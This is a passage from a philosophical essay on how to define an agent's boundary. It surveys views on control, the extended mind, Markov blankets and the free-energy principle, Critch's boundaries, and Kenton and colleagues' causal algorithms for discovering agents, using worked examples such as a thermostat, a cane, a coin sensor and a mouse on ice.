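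Sutton and Barto can answer the argument more simply, because they determine the boundary for one decision-making task at a time. If a task's actions are nerve signals, the agent can send them by assumption, and a stroke is an event the model omits, just as a model of computer chess omits power cuts. This blocks the argument at premise 4. It also makes the limit of control depend on which actions somebody chose to model, so the limit can't be the reason for choosing them.

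### Control inside the skin

Babcock and McShea keep the connection between agency and control but start from the boundary of the organism. They think that larger structures, which they call fields, guide smaller things inside them. Polarised light in the sky, for example, guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile. When a rip current carries a swimmer out to sea, the guiding field is outside her, and her movement is not an exercise of agency. A swimmer who heads out to escape some noisy children is guided by what she wants, which Babcock and McShea suggest is a large pattern of neural activity that directs smaller motor centres within it. In their view, an organism has more agency when more of its guidance comes from inside it.

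This leads to some odd results, which Babcock and McShea accept. A bacterium that follows a trail of food has less agency than one tumbling aimlessly where there is no food. When researchers fitted dung beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way, but Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetles gained agency. Even a hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation directs its eye.

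The results follow partly from how they define control. They adopt a definition that Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, on which A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Because this definition doesn't mention a target, a cat that keeps knocking a heater's switch on and off would control the room's temperature, and the lost beetle would control its legs as well as ever. Their own example of dice suggests a stricter notion. A thrower's movements determine how the dice land, but he doesn't control the result, and the obvious explanation is that he can't aim for a six.

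Babcock and McShea count an animal's systems for regulating its internal state as control it has over itself, and each adds something to its agency. The heart and liver therefore contribute even if the animal never thinks about them. An implanted pacemaker would presumably contribute too, even one that a cardiologist adjusts by radio. They concede that the boundary of an individual can be hard to find, and that for many behaviours an ant colony may be the agent and each ant mainly a part. This doesn't worry them, because agency comes in degrees. But measuring how much control is internal requires first deciding what counts as internal, so the theory can't be used to settle whether a cane does.

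### A hand, a heart, a liver, a pacemaker and a cane

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt distinguished movements that a person guides from movements that only happen in her body. For example, her pupils widen when the light fades. The widening serves a purpose, and a mechanism in her body adjusts it, but she doesn't guide it. Guiding a movement doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer if necessary.

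Guidance therefore doesn't require absolute control, and research on walking machines suggests that it can even work better with less. Clark (2008) describes machines whose legs swing well under their own weight, so the controller only has to push, damp and tweak a movement already under way. He calls the broader idea "ecological control". These machines walk more efficiently than ones whose controllers drive every joint, even though their controllers determine less of what the legs do.

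We can ask of each organ or device whether the person controls it, controls other things through it, or merely depends on it.

| | Does the person control it? | Does the person control other things through it? | Does the person depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Yes, by guiding it | Yes | For many tasks, though not for survival |
| Heart | Only indirectly, for example by running | No | Yes, from minute to minute |
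| Liver | Barely, through food and drink | No | Yes, over days |
| Pacemaker | No, a cardiologist sets it | No | Some patients do, from minute to minute |
| Blind man's cane | Yes, while he holds it | Yes, and he also senses through it | For getting about safely |

A thing doesn't lie inside an agent's boundary just because the agent depends on it. A person would die without air much sooner than without a liver, but the air in the room is not part of her.

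Frankfurt's distinction classifies movements, not organs, so it doesn't directly settle even the easiest case, the hand. When a spinal reflex pulls a person's hand off a hot stove, she doesn't guide the movement, but the hand is still part of her as an agent because she can guide it and regularly acts through it.

A runner with a heart-rate monitor can keep her pulse near 140 beats a minute by speeding up and slowing down. This is full control, since she has a target and adjusts to meet it, but she controls her pulse as a householder controls the temperature of a room, by changing something else. Such control is no more reason to count her heart as part of her than to count the room as part of the householder. The better reason is that her body regulates her heart and needs it. Ashby lists pulse rate among an animal's essential variables, which are closely linked quantities that must stay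 within limits for the animal to live. Blood pressure is another, and a drop in a man's systolic pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 is quickly fatal.

Whether her heart is inside therefore depends on which agent we mean. It is part of the organism that keeps itself alive, but for the person who decides where to run, it is a support, like a robot's battery. The same applies to her liver. By releasing sugar between meals, it helps control her blood sugar, a variable that she can neither perceive nor guide. It resembles one of the bioreactor's lower-level controllers, except that nobody deliberately sends it targets.

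Many pacemakers send a pulse when a heartbeat is late, which is roughly what the heart's own pacemaker cells should have done. If those cells belong to the organism because of the job they do, it is hard to exclude a device that has taken over the job merely because a factory made it. A cardiologist can change the device's rate, but drugs can also change the rate of the natural cells, so this doesn't exclude the device either. The person who decides and acts guides neither the cells nor the device, so both are supports for her.

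The cane is the hard case because its entries in the table are so close to the hand's. Its user guides it, acts through it and feels the pavement with it. Swarup (2025) remarks in *Agency in the Age of AI* that tools extend agency by widening the range of actions we can take. The cane does this, but a wider range of actions doesn't require a wider boundary. A ladder lets someone change a light bulb without becoming part of her. To place the cane inside the boundary, we would need a reason to think it does part of the controlling.

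### The extended mind

The best-known argument for counting things outside the skin as part of an agent is about thinking. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) consider cases in which a person and an external object act on each other and form a coupled system. Both play an active causal role and jointly govern behaviour, and removing the object makes the system less competent. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the object is part of the cognitive process.

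Their main principle, parity, is that a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would clearly count as cognitive inside the head. Clark illustrates this in *Memento's Revenge* with the video game Tetris. A player can rotate a falling shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. A future player might have an implant that does the same computation as the button when she commands it by thought, and a Martian might be born with such equipment. Clark argues that we would call the Martian's rotations mental, so it would be prejudice to exclude the others simply because of where they happen or how they got there.

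A second example concerns belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They require that such a resource be reliably available, that its information be easy to get at, and that its user trust that information more or less automatically. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book in a home library does not. Google on a phone doesn't meet them either, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there.

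Critics often reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street once he read it. Clark answers that we could equally say Inga believed only that her memory held the address. That would add a needless step to her case, and he thinks the critics' account adds one to Otto's.

A cane seems to meet all three conditions. Its user has it with him whenever he walks, trusts what he feels through it and gets the information at once. But a drop in competence when a part is removed is not enough to show that the part belongs to the cognitive system. Removing the heart would leave a person unable to do anything, including arithmetic, but the heart doesn't store the numbers or carry any digits. Clark and Chalmers avoid counting the heart only if their requirement that the parts jointly govern behaviour excludes organs that merely keep the person alive.

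Their conclusion is about minds, and extending it to agents requires a further step. Chalmers takes this step in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, where he writes that parts of his iPhone have become parts of him. Baker (2009) describes the heart of the thesis as the idea that we "expand the entities that we are" by coupling with things in our environment. Heersmink surveys recent work in *Varieties of the extended self* and concludes that the boundaries of selves shift across biological, artificial and social structures. The step assumes that an agent includes whatever realises its mental states. Even if that is true, it gives us a reason to include Otto's notebook but not his hand, which holds no beliefs.

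Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, persistent critics of the extended mind, object that coupling a thing to a mind doesn't make it part of that mind. One of their examples is the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat. The strip expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but its expansion doesn't extend into the air. Similarly, they argue, a thinker's coupling to a notebook shows only that the notebook affects his thinking.

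Adams and Aizawa also argue that cognition in fact stays in the brain. Their first reason, as Clark reports it, is that words on a page mean something only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that a person may picture overlapping circles to solve a logic problem, and that the picture is part of her thinking even though the meaning of the overlap is conventional. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how far every state in a cognitive process must have meaning of its own.

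Their other reason concerns scientific laws. Human memory shows regularities, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, and they doubt that any regularity would cover notebooks, photo albums and tattoos as well. Clark replies that nobody can know this without empirical research, and that processes inside the brain may be just as varied. He is more conservative about conscious experience. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna quotes him as arguing that if consciousness requires very fast processing, and the rest of the body filters out fast signals, then signals from the body and the world can only drive that processing from outside.

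The coupling objection defeats any argument that relies on two-way interaction alone, because the marble and the sculptor also interact. It does not defeat the parity principle, which depends on what the notebook does. But the dispute does little to settle whether the cane is part of the agent, because the cane has no meaning of its own and shows none of the regularities of memory, and the same is true of the bones in a hand.

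### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a test meant to separate the components of a mechanism from its causes and background conditions. A part of a system is a component in some activity if the two are mutually manipulable, meaning that intervening on the part changes the activity and intervening on the activity changes what the part does. The test applies to hands and canes as readily as to brains.

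Shortening a blind man's cane makes him cross a road more hesitantly, and asking him to start crossing makes the cane begin to sweep, so manipulation works in both directions. If a woman is sitting in a car and reading a street sign, stopping her heart would stop her reading, but giving her a sign to read barely changes her heartbeat. Small changes in her pulse don't affect which word she reads, either. Her heart is therefore a background condition for reading, which the competence test couldn't show.

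If she gets out and runs, though, her heart is a component in her running, because a slower heart would slow her down and running faster makes her heart beat faster. Her liver is also a component on a long run, because it releases more sugar as she exercises and she tires if it doesn't. Whether a pacemaker counts depends on the model. Some detect movement and raise the heart rate to match, but one with a fixed rate fails half of the test because it keeps the same rhythm whatever she does.

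Craver's test has two weaknesses as a way of finding an agent's boundary. First, we can intervene on the man's crossing only by changing something that contributes to it, such as what he hears or how he moves his legs, so an intervention on the whole is hard to distinguish from an ordinary cause acting on a part. The more serious weakness is that the test applies only to things that are already parts of the system, so we have to decide whether the cane is part of the man before we can use the test. Without that restriction, two people dancing together would be components of each other's dancing, and the room would be a component in the thermostat's switching.

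If we treat the man and his cane as one system, the test shows that the cane is a component in his crossing, much as his legs are. It doesn't show that the cane is a component in his conversation after he sits down and puts it under the chair. Similarly, a heart is a component in running but a background condition for reading. Each result holds for one activity, and an agent engages in many, so the test doesn't yield a single list of the agent's parts.

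## Boundaries drawn by statistical independence

The limit of control and Craver's test both depend on what happens when someone intervenes. Another approach is to observe a system without intervening and ask which variables carry information about which others. Suppose an agent's inside and its surroundings affect each other only through a layer between them. Someone who knows the full state of that layer should then learn nothing more about one side by examining the other. If such a layer exists, perhaps we can find the agent's boundary from the statistics instead of choosing it.

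### What a Markov blanket is

The usual name for such a layer is a Markov blanket, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning with graphs of variables. If μ stands for the variables inside, η for those outside and b for those in between, b is a Markov blanket when

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

This means that once we know b, learning η doesn't change what we should expect of μ, and vice versa. Equivalently, the mutual information between inside and outside is zero given b.

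In a causal graph without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the heated room, the target G has no causes in the graph. Its only direct effect is the heater's state H, whose other direct cause is the thermometer reading M, so the blanket of G is M and H. Suppose different occupants choose different targets. Someone who knows only that the heater is on can learn about the target from the room's temperature, since a warm room with the heater running suggests a high target. If she also knows the thermometer reading, she learns nothing more about the target from the room's temperature.

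The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues divide a blanket into sensory variables, which the inside does not directly influence, and active variables, which the outside does not directly influence. The thermometer reading is sensory and the heater's state is active.

### Friston's account of things and agents

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, define a thing "stipulatively" by its Markov blanket. In a bacillus, the cell membrane supplies the sensory variables, and the protein filaments beneath it supply the active ones. The agent consists of the blanket and whatever it encloses. *Multiscale integration*, a paper in the same tradition, describes a cell as assembling its own boundary from a soup of molecules. The cell must maintain this boundary or it will dissolve into its surroundings.

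The free-energy principle is a claim about anything that has a blanket and stays in a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its conditions no longer change. Friston and colleagues argue that we can describe such a thing as inferring what lies outside it. Each value of the blanket corresponds to an average value of the inside and a probability distribution over the outside. Each average inside value can therefore stand for beliefs about the outside, and changes on the inside can stand for changes in those beliefs.

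For the thermostat, this account gives the answer most people would expect. The reading, the heater's state and the target belong to the agent, and the temperatures belong to the room. However, the formula for a blanket is symmetric. M and H separate the room from the target just as they separate the target from the room, so the formula does not determine which side is the agent.

### A coin, a sensor and a memory

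An agent with memory poses a more basic problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin outside an agent and then leaves it alone. At each step, a sensor reports heads or tails. It is wrong one time in ten, and its errors are independent. The agent stores the previous reading. The coin affects this memory only through the sensor, but the current reading is not a blanket between them, because the stored reading still gives evidence about the coin when the current reading is known.

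To check, we can work out how much the coin tells us about the memory when we already know the current reading:

1. Two readings disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Given the current reading, our uncertainty about the remembered one is therefore about 0.68 bits.
2. If we also know how the coin landed, the only remaining question is whether the remembered reading was wrong. That has a probability of 0.1, which leaves about 0.47 bits.
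3. The difference, about 0.21 bits, is the information that the coin and the memory share given the current reading.

The current reading is therefore not a blanket. The shared information that prevents it from being one is also what makes the memory useful. If the remembered and current readings agree, they are almost 99% likely to be right, compared with 90% for one reading alone. A longer memory takes the current reading further from being a blanket. Given the current reading, an agent that remembers two earlier readings shares 0.33 bits with the coin, and with a long enough memory the figure approaches 0.47 bits, which is all the uncertainty that the current reading leaves.

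Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) address the same problem in *Memory and Markov Blankets*. If the retina is a blanket between a person's brain and the things she sees, closing her eyes should make her forget what she saw. They reply that inside and outside need to be independent only in the steady state, after random disturbances have erased the effects of the starting conditions. An observation sets new starting conditions. Until the system settles again, the inside can hold information about the outside that the current blanket lacks. In their simulation of one internal, one blanket and one external variable, the two sides become dependent for a while and then independent again.

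This shows that memory is compatible with a steady-state blanket, but Parr and colleagues built that blanket into the simulation. A system with memory need not have one. If someone turns the coin over at random, one step in ten on average, the coin and the memory still share about 0.12 bits given the current reading, however long the system runs. This is because recent readings still give information about the coin.

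A more general repair is to include past readings in the blanket. Once we know the current and previous readings, the memory adds no information about the coin, because it is a copy of a reading we already have. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, apply the blanket to paths, where a variable's path is the series of all its values over time. If inside and outside never influence each other directly, they are independent given the blanket's entire path. Da Costa and colleagues likewise allow an agent's responses to depend on everything it has observed and done.

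Including the history creates two problems. If the agent might remember any past reading, the blanket needs all of them. Twenty readings of heads or tails have more than a million possible sequences, so checking for independence by counting cases quickly becomes impractical. We also can't find the boundary at a particular moment, since most of its variables are in the past.

The test also becomes too easy to pass. Suppose a technician in another building keeps a log of the sensor's readings. Once we know the readings, we can learn nothing more about the coin from the log, so under the formula we can count the log as part of the agent's inside. We could avoid the need for a history by putting the memory in the blanket, but then this agent would have nothing left inside.

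### Two conditions under one name

The coin never influences the memory directly, but the two are still dependent given the current reading. A lack of direct influence is therefore different from statistical independence. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) notes that different papers on the free-energy principle have used different ones of these two conditions to define a blanket, and proves with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other. Variables can be independent despite direct influence if several influences cancel out, much as the householder's cooling hid the effect of the weather on the indoor temperature.

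Biehl and colleagues also question whether the names "sensory" and "active" still make sense under an extra condition that some later papers adopt. The condition forces the variables into a chain, in which sensory variables no longer influence the inside directly and active variables no longer influence the outside directly.

Biehl and colleagues' most serious criticism is of the principle's central lemma. The lemma uses a quantity called free energy, which combines how improbable a system's condition is with how far its implied beliefs about the outside are from the correct ones. According to the lemma, we can rewrite the motion of the inside and the active variables as following the slope of this quantity. Biehl and colleagues show that the lemma, taken literally, can fail even when both blanket conditions hold. They conclude that the papers they examined don't justify describing the inside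 as making inferences, though they leave open whether someone could repair the argument.

Friston and colleagues accept that neither condition implies the other and that early versions of the theory didn't make this clear. They reply that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, and specify which interactions must be absent. They describe the chain as a special case that may be common in simple cells, and say that in the general case sensory variables influence the inside directly. This reply protects the principle by narrowing its scope, so having a surface is not enough for the principle to apply to an animal. Someone has to check whether the animal satisfies both conditions.

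Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time, whereas an agent and its environment have both. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to other critics, is more optimistic about how common blankets are, citing work in which the probability of finding one approaches 1 as systems gain more variables. That work uses "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and an index that is zero for a perfect blanket. If the result holds widely, it defends the principle against the objection that many systems have no blanket. But it also makes a blanket weaker evidence of an agent, because nearly every large system would contain one.

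### Critch's directed blankets

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, wanted a definition of a living system's boundary that would also measure how well the boundary holds. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world at each time step into four parts. The viscera, V, are the system's interior. The boundary has an active part, A, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part, P, which the environment mainly controls. The environment, E, is everything else. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

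He then measures leakage in each direction. With a prime (′) marking the next time step, the two quantities are

Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

These are combined over time, for example by averaging. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state, including its passive boundary, already gives. It would be positive if X-rays damaged cells deep in a person's body without affecting any of her senses. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak outwards. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

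Critch's measure handles memory better than a blanket of present variables does. In the coin example, the agent's next memory is a copy of the current reading, which is already part of P, so infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, because once we know how the coin landed, the memory doesn't help us predict the next reading. The 0.21 bits don't count as a leak, because the measure counts only information beyond what the agent already remembers. The boundary therefore doesn't need a history. But the technician's log would still pass, since it also gets its information only from the sensor.

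Critch adds a requirement that the system's decisions preserve its boundary. He defines a decision rule as a function from V, A and P to the next V and A, like a policy that also covers changes to the agent's interior. If such a rule predicts the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero. A living system makes decisions that let the rule keep describing it. Critch prefers this to Friston's picture because he thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything.

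On this account, a boundary can be breached without being violated. For example, when two paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each can be following its own decision rule.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, praised the definition in the comments but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. He expected some parts to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. In a handshake, for example, both people determine how each hand moves. Critch suggested scoring how much each side controls each feature and assigning it to the side with the higher score. Garrabrant replied that this would produce a division by definition, but not necessarily a natural one. He also thought that the boundary should belong to both the agent and the environment.

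### Ignoring the variables in between

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, gives up looking for an exact boundary. He starts by observing that distant things affect each other only through a few summary facts, because random disturbances between them wipe out the other details. To work out how one star moves a distant one, we need the first star's mass, position and momentum, but not the motion of each particle in it.

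Wentworth applies the same idea to a laptop running a program that multiplies 12 by 5 and adds 3. Someone across the desk sees 63 on the screen and learns nothing about the voltage in any particular transistor. The output summarizes what matters about the laptop to distant things, and the input summarizes what matters about those things to the laptop. The description leaves out the air molecules, cables and other noisy variables in between. On this view, a person and a program that acts as an agent both have boundaries in the same sense.

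This explains why it often doesn't matter whether we say a person begins at her eye, her photoreceptors or her optic nerve. All three carry much the same information about a distant tree. Her choices give a clearer criterion for where her outputs begin, though Wentworth allows some freedom there too, and a driver might count her car as part of herself. One consequence is that an agent can be uncertain about its own inputs, because noise lies between the distant facts and the signals that reach it.

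The account depends on what we choose to count as far away. The difference between the eye and the nerve matters to a surgeon with an electrode in the optic nerve, and the summary that was enough for the tree leaves out information she needs. Stars also have boundaries of this kind, so the account can identify where a thing ends without showing that the thing is an agent.

### Agents that move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Garrabrant's co-author Abram Demski (2023) presents an objection that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. He considers a model in which each variable describes what is at one place at one time, so a blanket is a fixed set of places and times. That works for an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path, but most agents move in response to what happens around them.

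Suppose a cat goes to the kitchen if it hears a tin open and otherwise goes to the garden. A blanket around the kitchen at noon doesn't contain the cat if it is in the garden. A blanket around both places always contains the cat, but also many other things. Waiting to see where the cat goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in a model before we learn the values of its variables. We could instead build a model with variables for the cat wherever it is, but then we would have identified the cat before looking for its boundary.

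A commenter named John replied that Demski was considering only "structural" blankets, which cut a causal graph in two. A blanket can also be a quantity calculated from the underlying variables, such as the temperature of the cat's skin wherever the cat is. Demski added a note accepting that his argument made an unnecessary assumption. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which records an earlier conversation, also notes that he changed his mind.

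John conceded that the simplest version of the theory still lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski pointed out that calculated variables may not fit the original causal graph, so we may no longer be able to say which of them are inputs and which are outputs. Another commenter suggested building a higher-level causal model in which each intervention corresponds to one in the detailed model. This might restore the distinction, but it would not determine which higher-level variables to use.

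### Many blankets, most of them around things that are not agents

Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that writers on the free-energy principle confuse two uses of Markov blankets. Blankets began as a tool for making inferences in a model. These writers then used them to mark physical boundaries between agents and their environments, although a feature of a model is not necessarily a feature of the world.

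The heated room shows that the blanket can depend on which variables the graph includes. Without the thermometer reading in the graph, the target's blanket consists of the heater's state and the room's temperature, so the room's temperature, which was outside the thermostat, becomes part of its boundary. One could argue that the graph with the thermometer is better because it includes more of the actual mechanism, but we could also add the wire, the current in it and the magnetic switch, and each addition might move the blanket again.

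Even a single graph usually contains many blankets. In the example of the person turning on a lamp, once we know her hand's position, we learn nothing more about the lamp from the nerve, and once we know the switch's position, we learn nothing more from either the nerve or the hand. Both the hand and the switch are therefore blankets, so independence, like channel capacity, doesn't determine whether she ends at her hand or at the switch.

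Many blankets also surround things that are not agents. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries. Critch's extra requirement doesn't obviously exclude the rock, because he allows any function of the right type as a decision rule, and a rule under which the rock stays as it is would describe it well for centuries. Critch avoids the word "agent" partly because many of the living systems he has in mind are not very agent-like.

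We could reasonably use a blanket only to identify a thing, and use other conditions to decide whether the thing is an agent. We would still need a way to choose among the blankets.

### Detecting blankets from data

Beck and Ramstead offer a way to choose among possible blankets. They point out that every small part of a physical system has a blanket at every moment, and that the number of blankets grows very quickly with the number of parts. An exact search is computationally intractable in general. Many writers on the free-energy principle narrow the field by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements throughout. But then a flame moving down a fuse would have no blanket, because it burns different material as it goes, while any arbitrary piece of the fuse would have one. People would also pose a problem, since they replace much of their matter as they live.

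Beck and Ramstead's algorithm lets the blanket move by labelling each observed element at each time as inside, boundary or environment. An element can't go directly from inside to environment. The algorithm also summarises each group with a few hidden variables. It looks for labels and hidden variables that predict the data well while keeping the overall description simple. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each simulated system and reported the run with the best score.

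The results include some that seem natural:

- **A burning fuse.** After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse.
- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls. The most common solution counted the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the still ones as the environment. Another counted the still balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.
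- **A cell-like cluster of simulated particles.** The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five, including a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus.

The flame shows that a blanket can persist while its material is completely replaced, and the cradle shows that the data can support more than one reasonable division. In the particle simulation, the algorithm labeled the membrane differently as it developed, though a biologist might see one membrane changing. These are small simulations, and the cradle and the fuse contain no agents, so they are evidence that the method can find objects, but not that it can find agents.

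Beck and Ramstead say that the labels need not have any metaphysical significance and that a good label helps with prediction and compression. This view largely answers the criticism by Bruineberg and colleagues, but it makes the boundary depend on what the observer measures and wants to predict. They also show that a blanket's statistics contain both the agent's policy and a corresponding rule for the environment. Two systems that differ internally therefore count as the same type if their boundaries behave identically in the same surroundings.

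### Searching for integration or for useful information

Integrated information theory offers another way to find the boundary, which it places around the group of variables with the largest integrated information, Φ. Φ measures how much a group as a whole constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate it, one divides the group in two where the division makes the least difference and measures how much of that constraint is lost. Unlike a Markov blanket, Φ depends on the results of interventions and measures how strongly the variables inside the boundary constrain one another.

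*Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, 2018) tested this on a model with one sensor, one motor and one environment variable. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects both the environment and the sensor. When the motor's direct effect on the sensor is strong, the sensor and motor have the highest Φ, so the boundary separates them from the environment. When it is weak, all three variables together have the highest Φ. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary shifts back and forth from moment to moment.

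Aguilera and colleagues propose that this shifting is a sign of agency, because an agent connects itself to parts of its environment and disconnects from them again. Let ΔΦ be the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of all three variables. Their measure is

Agency = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

If the same group always has the higher Φ, the score is zero. If ΔΦ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1.

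They then used simulated evolution to produce agents that had to stay in the lighted half of a two-square world, and varied how strongly agent and environment affected each other. At most strengths, the majority of the best agents scored zero. Most scored above zero only near one intermediate strength, where the researchers think the task was possible but not easy. The measure may therefore detect something that helps with certain problems, but it is hard to accept as a measure of agency when so many successful agents score zero. Very strong feedback is also a problem for the measure, because it gives the agent a clear boundary by making it almost insensitive to its environment.

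Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert link the boundary to survival. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that helps the system to keep existing. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between system and environment, leave each otherwise unchanged, and compare how well the system persists with and without those correlations. If a bacterium starves sooner when its internal chemistry is no longer correlated with the location of food, that correlation carried semantic information. One can repeat the calculation for different ways of dividing the world into system and environment, and look for divisions that give the system a large amount of semantic information.

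This measure gives the rock a score close to zero, because the rock lasts just as long whether or not its condition matches its surroundings. The thermostat also scores close to zero, because scrambling its readings makes the room too cold or too hot without damaging the thermostat. That may be right if an agent has to keep itself going, but the measure would also leave out what a chess player knows about the board, since losing the game doesn't affect her survival.

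## Boundaries drawn by adaptation to consequences

A rock and a thermostat can both have a Markov blanket, but somebody chose the thermostat's rule for its effect on the temperature. They would have chosen a different rule if heaters cooled rooms, but we could watch the room for years without learning this. Kenton and colleagues propose defining agents by such counterfactuals, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

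One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. The rock that blocks a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

The definition builds on Dennett's view that reasons move an agent's behaviour. Laurent Orseau and colleagues have a rival proposal, in which a system is an agent if naming a goal makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with only two possible actions behaves so simply that naming a goal doesn't shorten the description. They also object that the proposal depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent merely because it happens to be the best size for stopping the water.

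### Variables and their mechanisms

The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle square of a row of three. It chooses to go left or right (D) and ends up in one of the outer squares (X). The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as it intends with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse chooses without seeing it. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows are D → X → U.

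A mouse that heads right can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when it is on the left. The probability of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Heading left succeeds the other 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. The mouse should also head left if p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide the opposite way on the ice and end up on the right. If both changes happen, heading right is best again.

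A mechanised structural causal model treats p, q and the mouse's policy as variables too. Each ordinary, object-level variable has one mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on its direct causes. In the mouse example, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is the placing of the cheese, and D̃ is the policy. Each mechanism variable has an arrow to its own object-level variable, and mechanism variables can also have arrows to one another. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and the cheese, so there are arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃.

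These two arrows run in the opposite direction from those below them. The mouse's choice affects where it ends up, and its policy depends on how that effect works. The mouse has learned about the ice beforehand, so nothing travels back in time. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

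Causal modellers commonly assume there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in every country, however mountainous the country is. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails wherever a system contains an agent, because the agent's policy depends on how other things work.

The model also distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Suppose experimenters put the mouse in the same three squares every day, and it learns only from previous days. If they put sand on the ice and leave it there, they intervene on the mechanism X̃, and the mouse can adapt. If they push the mouse into the left square on one day, after it has finished learning, they intervene on X, and the push comes too late to affect the mouse's policy.

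### What an agent values for itself

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but presumably the mouse wants the cheese and has no preference about where it stands. To test this, Kenton and colleagues cut variables off from their effects by changing the mechanism of each affected variable so that the variable no longer depends on its usual object-level causes. An agent can take the cut into account because it changes a mechanism.

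An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after we cut W off from everything it directly affects.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after we cut V off from everything it directly affects.

Condition 1 shows that W matters in itself, not only for what it leads to. Condition 2 shows that V adapts because of its effects, since it stops adapting when it has none.

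The arrow from the placement of the cheese to the policy is terminal. U has no effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut for condition 1. For condition 2, if the experimenters carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, its choice makes no difference, so its policy stops responding to where the cheese is.

The arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal. If the experimenters toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was useful only as a way of getting cheese.

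### The two algorithms

In principle, experimenters could find all of this out without knowing in advance that there is a mouse. Algorithm 1 draws the graph:

1. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, and vary one of the pair. If the probabilities of the other change, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every ordered pair and for different settings of the other variables.
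2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable pointing to it. If not, stop and report an error.
3. Apply the two conditions to every arrow between mechanisms, and mark the terminal ones.

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to label the object-level variables:

1. If a terminal arrow goes into a variable's mechanism, the variable is a decision.
2. If a terminal arrow leaves a variable's mechanism, the variable is a utility.
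3. Every other variable is a matter of chance.
4. If a chain of terminal arrows connects the mechanisms of several variables, those variables belong to the same agent.

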